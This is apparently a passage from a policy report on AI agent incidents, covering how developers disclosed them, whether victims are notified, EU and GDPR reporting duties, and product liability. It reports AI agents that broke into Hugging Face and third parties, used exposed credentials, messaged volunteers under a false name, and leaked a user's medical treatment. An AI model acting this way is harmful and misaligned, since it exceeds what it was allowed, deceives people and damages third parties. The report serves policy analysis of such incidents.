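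Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with the public models it hosts. The company later found no sign that a database had been copied in bulk from the machines it examined. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that data could still have left by a route the logs don't show. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services*, reports that the agents also reached third parties beyond Hugging Face. OpenAI found that the agents had used other third parties' publicly exposed credentials in the attack.

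The delay before a victim hears of an incident is the time the developer takes to notice it plus the time it takes to tell them. Nearly all of Anthropic's delay was in noticing. It searched 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July and told the three organisations on 27 July, so at most six days passed between starting the search and telling them. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would not have helped them between April and July. They hadn't noticed the intrusions themselves, so they depended on Anthropic to look and then tell them. Anthropic deserves some credit for doing both, since it could have avoided an embarrassing report by never searching its records.

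These tests are a poor guide to ordinary products because the testers had reduced the safeguards and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs and no resulting harm, and warns against reading this as a failure rate for products on sale. But the volunteers on the open-source project had not agreed to take part in any test.

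### Do the October practices leave victims out?

Ariel Parnes, the executive who complained in TechRadar that the practices neglect victims, co-founded Mitiga, which sells security services to organisations like those the agents broke into. His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, and readers can check his complaint against the document.

He is at least partly wrong about notification. Under the eighth practice, developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties whose systems it used only to reach the final target. Developers should also give timelines and transcripts to the victims' own investigators. That would have helped Hugging Face, which spent days studying an intruder it couldn't identify. The practices on preparation include a channel for outsiders to report problems, so a victim that notices first has somebody to contact.

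His objection is stronger for people who don't own a compromised system. A volunteer whom AISI's agent messaged under a false name may not have had a computer broken into, in which case a duty to notify the owners of compromised systems doesn't cover him. It doesn't cover the patient's sister either. Her history is in the practice's database, and a developer could follow the eighth practice by notifying the database's owner and never contacting her.

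The practices are also voluntary, so no regulator can use them to punish a laboratory that takes months to tell its victims. Legal advice may also discourage disclosure. The National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under counsel's direction where appropriate, so that legal privilege protects the findings. That is sensible for a company expecting a lawsuit, but the person most likely to sue is the victim who needs the transcript. Contracts can settle some of this in advance for customers, but other people harmed have no contract with the company, so their protection has to come from law.

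### Different reports for accidents and attacks

Incident reports help other people only if they contain the right facts. The OECD is developing a common format for reporting AI incidents. *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, a post that contributors wrote in their own names for the OECD's policy blog, argues that one set of fields won't work for both accidents and attacks.

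They give the example of a home security camera. If it systematically fails to recognise people with certain facial features as human, readers of the report need to know who was harmed, how badly and in what circumstances. If people alter their faces to hide from the camera, readers also need to know how easy the trick is, how many people know it, how common the camera is and whether other products share its parts. Requiring those extra details for every accident would make it harder to find the facts that matter for purposes such as a discrimination complaint.

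Accident reports and attack reports also need different levels of secrecy. Publishing an accident lets other operators look for the same fault, and usually does little harm beyond embarrassment and some loss of privacy for those involved, but publishing an attack can teach it to new attackers. The contributors therefore apply the security profession's usual rule, which is to publicize a weakness that attackers already know and to keep one that few people know secret until the vendor has fixed it.

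One of their examples shows why the two systems need to be connected. A British traffic camera read the writing on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and an unrelated person received a fine. This was an accident, but anyone who reads about it could get another person fined on purpose by wearing a shirt with that person's plate number on it. The contributors want a clear route for passing a safety report to the security team when it may reveal a weakness like this.

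An incident can also fall outside existing definitions. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* quote a US statute covering events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", or that break laws or security policies. According to the Technology Policy Institute's (2026) summary of submissions to NIST, Anthropic and Microsoft said that such definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The calendar agent that told colleagues about a user's medical treatment is an example, because it had permission for every step.

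Near misses are worth reporting too, because they happen more often than disasters and nobody has been hurt yet. Eurasia Review proposes recording the task, the boundary the agent crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. A shared format would let a developer in one country recognise a failure that a tester found in another.

### Disclosing weaknesses before criminals use them

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a weakness tells the vendor privately and publishes it on an agreed date, after the vendor has had time to fix it. Aim Security and Microsoft did this with EchoLeak.

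The vendor has to make it safe for researchers to report flaws honestly. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) advises every company to publish a policy covering what testing it allows and forbids, where to send reports, what legal protection researchers get, and how long they should wait before publishing their findings. It warns against reflexively threatening researchers, which discourages others from reporting. Reports are becoming more frequent because AI tools now find flaws quickly, so even a small developer needs someone to read them.

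The process suits a flaw like EchoLeak's, where Microsoft could change its own servers. It works less well for weaknesses in the model:

- A jailbreak has no faulty line of code to correct. If retraining cuts its success rate from 40% to 2%, the finder and the vendor can reasonably disagree about whether the vendor has fixed it.
- The same attack may work on many companies' models. The finder would have to warn all those companies, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.
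- Nobody can recall an open model. Publishing the attack leaves every existing copy exposed, while silence leaves its operators, including small ones like the clinic, unaware of a danger that criminals may discover for themselves.
- Conventional software flaws get a number in a public catalogue, CVE, so that everybody knows which one they are discussing. Some submissions to NIST called for an equivalent for AI.

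A waiting period before an attack is published still makes sense for models, but it serves a different purpose. It gives vendors time to reduce the attack's success rate and operators time to tighten permissions, so the finder should publish advice on permissions along with the attack.

### Reporting duties in Europe

Two European laws make part of this mandatory. Article 73 of the AI Act covers harm from any cause, and Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act covers attacks and security failures, even if no one was hurt.

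| | AI Act, Article 73 | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider of a high-risk AI system | The manufacturer of a product with digital elements |
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | A vulnerability that a malicious actor is exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security |
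| Who receives it | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | The national cyber-incident team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Deadline | 15 days after learning of it, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | A warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72; a final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the fuller notice of a severe incident |
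| Whom else to tell | No duty to tell the injured person | Affected users and, where appropriate, all users |
| Start | In practice with the high-risk rules, from 2 December 2027 | 11 September 2026 |

The AI Act's reporting deadlines are outer limits. A provider has to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely, and it can send an incomplete report first. Before telling the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. An engineer who retrains the model right after an accident could therefore break the law, even with good intentions. Operators have to inform the provider when they identify a serious incident.

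Neither law would have required anyone to report the crash that the man with epilepsy caused. He and the cyclist suffered serious harm, but an assistant that forwards approved prescriptions probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply because there was no attacker or security failure. This gap is hard to defend if the purpose of reporting is to prevent further accidents.

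Data protection law protects the patient's sister better. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, an organisation that loses control of personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, it must also tell them directly without undue delay. These rules cover everyone the data identifies, and they apply to accidents as well as attacks. The 40 misdirected test results would very likely qualify, and if one of the letters mentioned the sister's illness, the practice would have to consider whether to write to her as well.

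The United States has no equivalent general duty for AI incidents. A Senate bill would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

### Who pays for the harm

Notifying victims doesn't compensate them for their injuries. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody was careless, and it counts software as a product. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The publisher of the assistant's underlying model might therefore escape liability, but the company that sells the assistant would not.

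Any person harmed can claim, including a bystander who never used the product. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. Companies can't claim, so Hugging Face couldn't use it. A leak of the sister's diagnosis wouldn't qualify by itself, though data protection law gives her a separate right to compensation.

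The Directive doesn't apply in England, but if the practice were in Dublin and had bought the assistant in 2027, the cyclist could bring a claim under it against the manufacturer. She would have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused her injury. She could argue that software which treats an acknowledgement from the wrong pharmacy as a success isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer would answer that the practice failed to update an address, and that a man without his tablets shouldn't have driven. If she proves her case, under Article 13 the fault of the practice and the driver doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes her. The driver's claim is weaker because a court can reduce it for his own fault.

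Under the same article, if an impostor exploits a weakness in the assistant and a patient goes without medicine, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming the impostor. The Directive's preamble mentions the case of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. But the patient still has to show that the product lacked the safety she could expect, because a successful attack doesn't prove that it was defective. In deciding this, a court must take account of cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. A manufacturer that could have prevented the harm with a security update can't defend itself by saying the software was sound when it was sold.

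The Directive allows manufacturers a defence, which member states can exclude, for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time. This defence is a poor fit for planted instructions, known as prompt injection. Manufacturers may plead that engineers still can't fully prevent it, but engineers discovered it years ago.

Proof is the hardest part for a bystander, who has no access to the logs. Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. These rules apply to manufacturers, not operators. A claim that the practice was careless would depend on ordinary Irish negligence law, because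 in 2025 the European Commission dropped a companion proposal on fault-based claims involving AI.

The injured patient's claim is less certain under American law. State law mostly governs liability, and in many states a criminal's deliberate act can count as a superseding cause, which breaks the causal link between the first party's mistake and the injury. The traditional exception is that a company remains liable if the criminal's act was the very danger it should have guarded against. The patient's lawyer would argue that everyone in the industry knew about planted instructions, while the manufacturer's lawyer would argue that nobody could have predicted this particular attack, and it is hard to know which argument a given court would accept.

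The lawsuit over the best-known hacked car didn't settle whether a criminal's act would excuse the manufacturer. Owners sued Fiat Chrysler after Miller and Valasek took control of the Jeep, but a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in 2022 because they hadn't shown any injury. No criminal had hacked their cars, so the judges didn't have to decide that question.

When an agent attacks somebody unprompted, there is no criminal whose act the developer can call a superseding cause, as it usually would. The developer would have to argue instead that it couldn't have foreseen what its own agent would do. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks investigators may ask whether the agent understood that it was acting on real systems, since this could affect how they judge foreseeability and supervision. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's advice to companies,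 already describes the legal risk from such agents as foreseeable. The incidents disclosed in 2026 make it less convincing for any developer to claim that it couldn't have foreseen such an attack, even if it never searched its own records.
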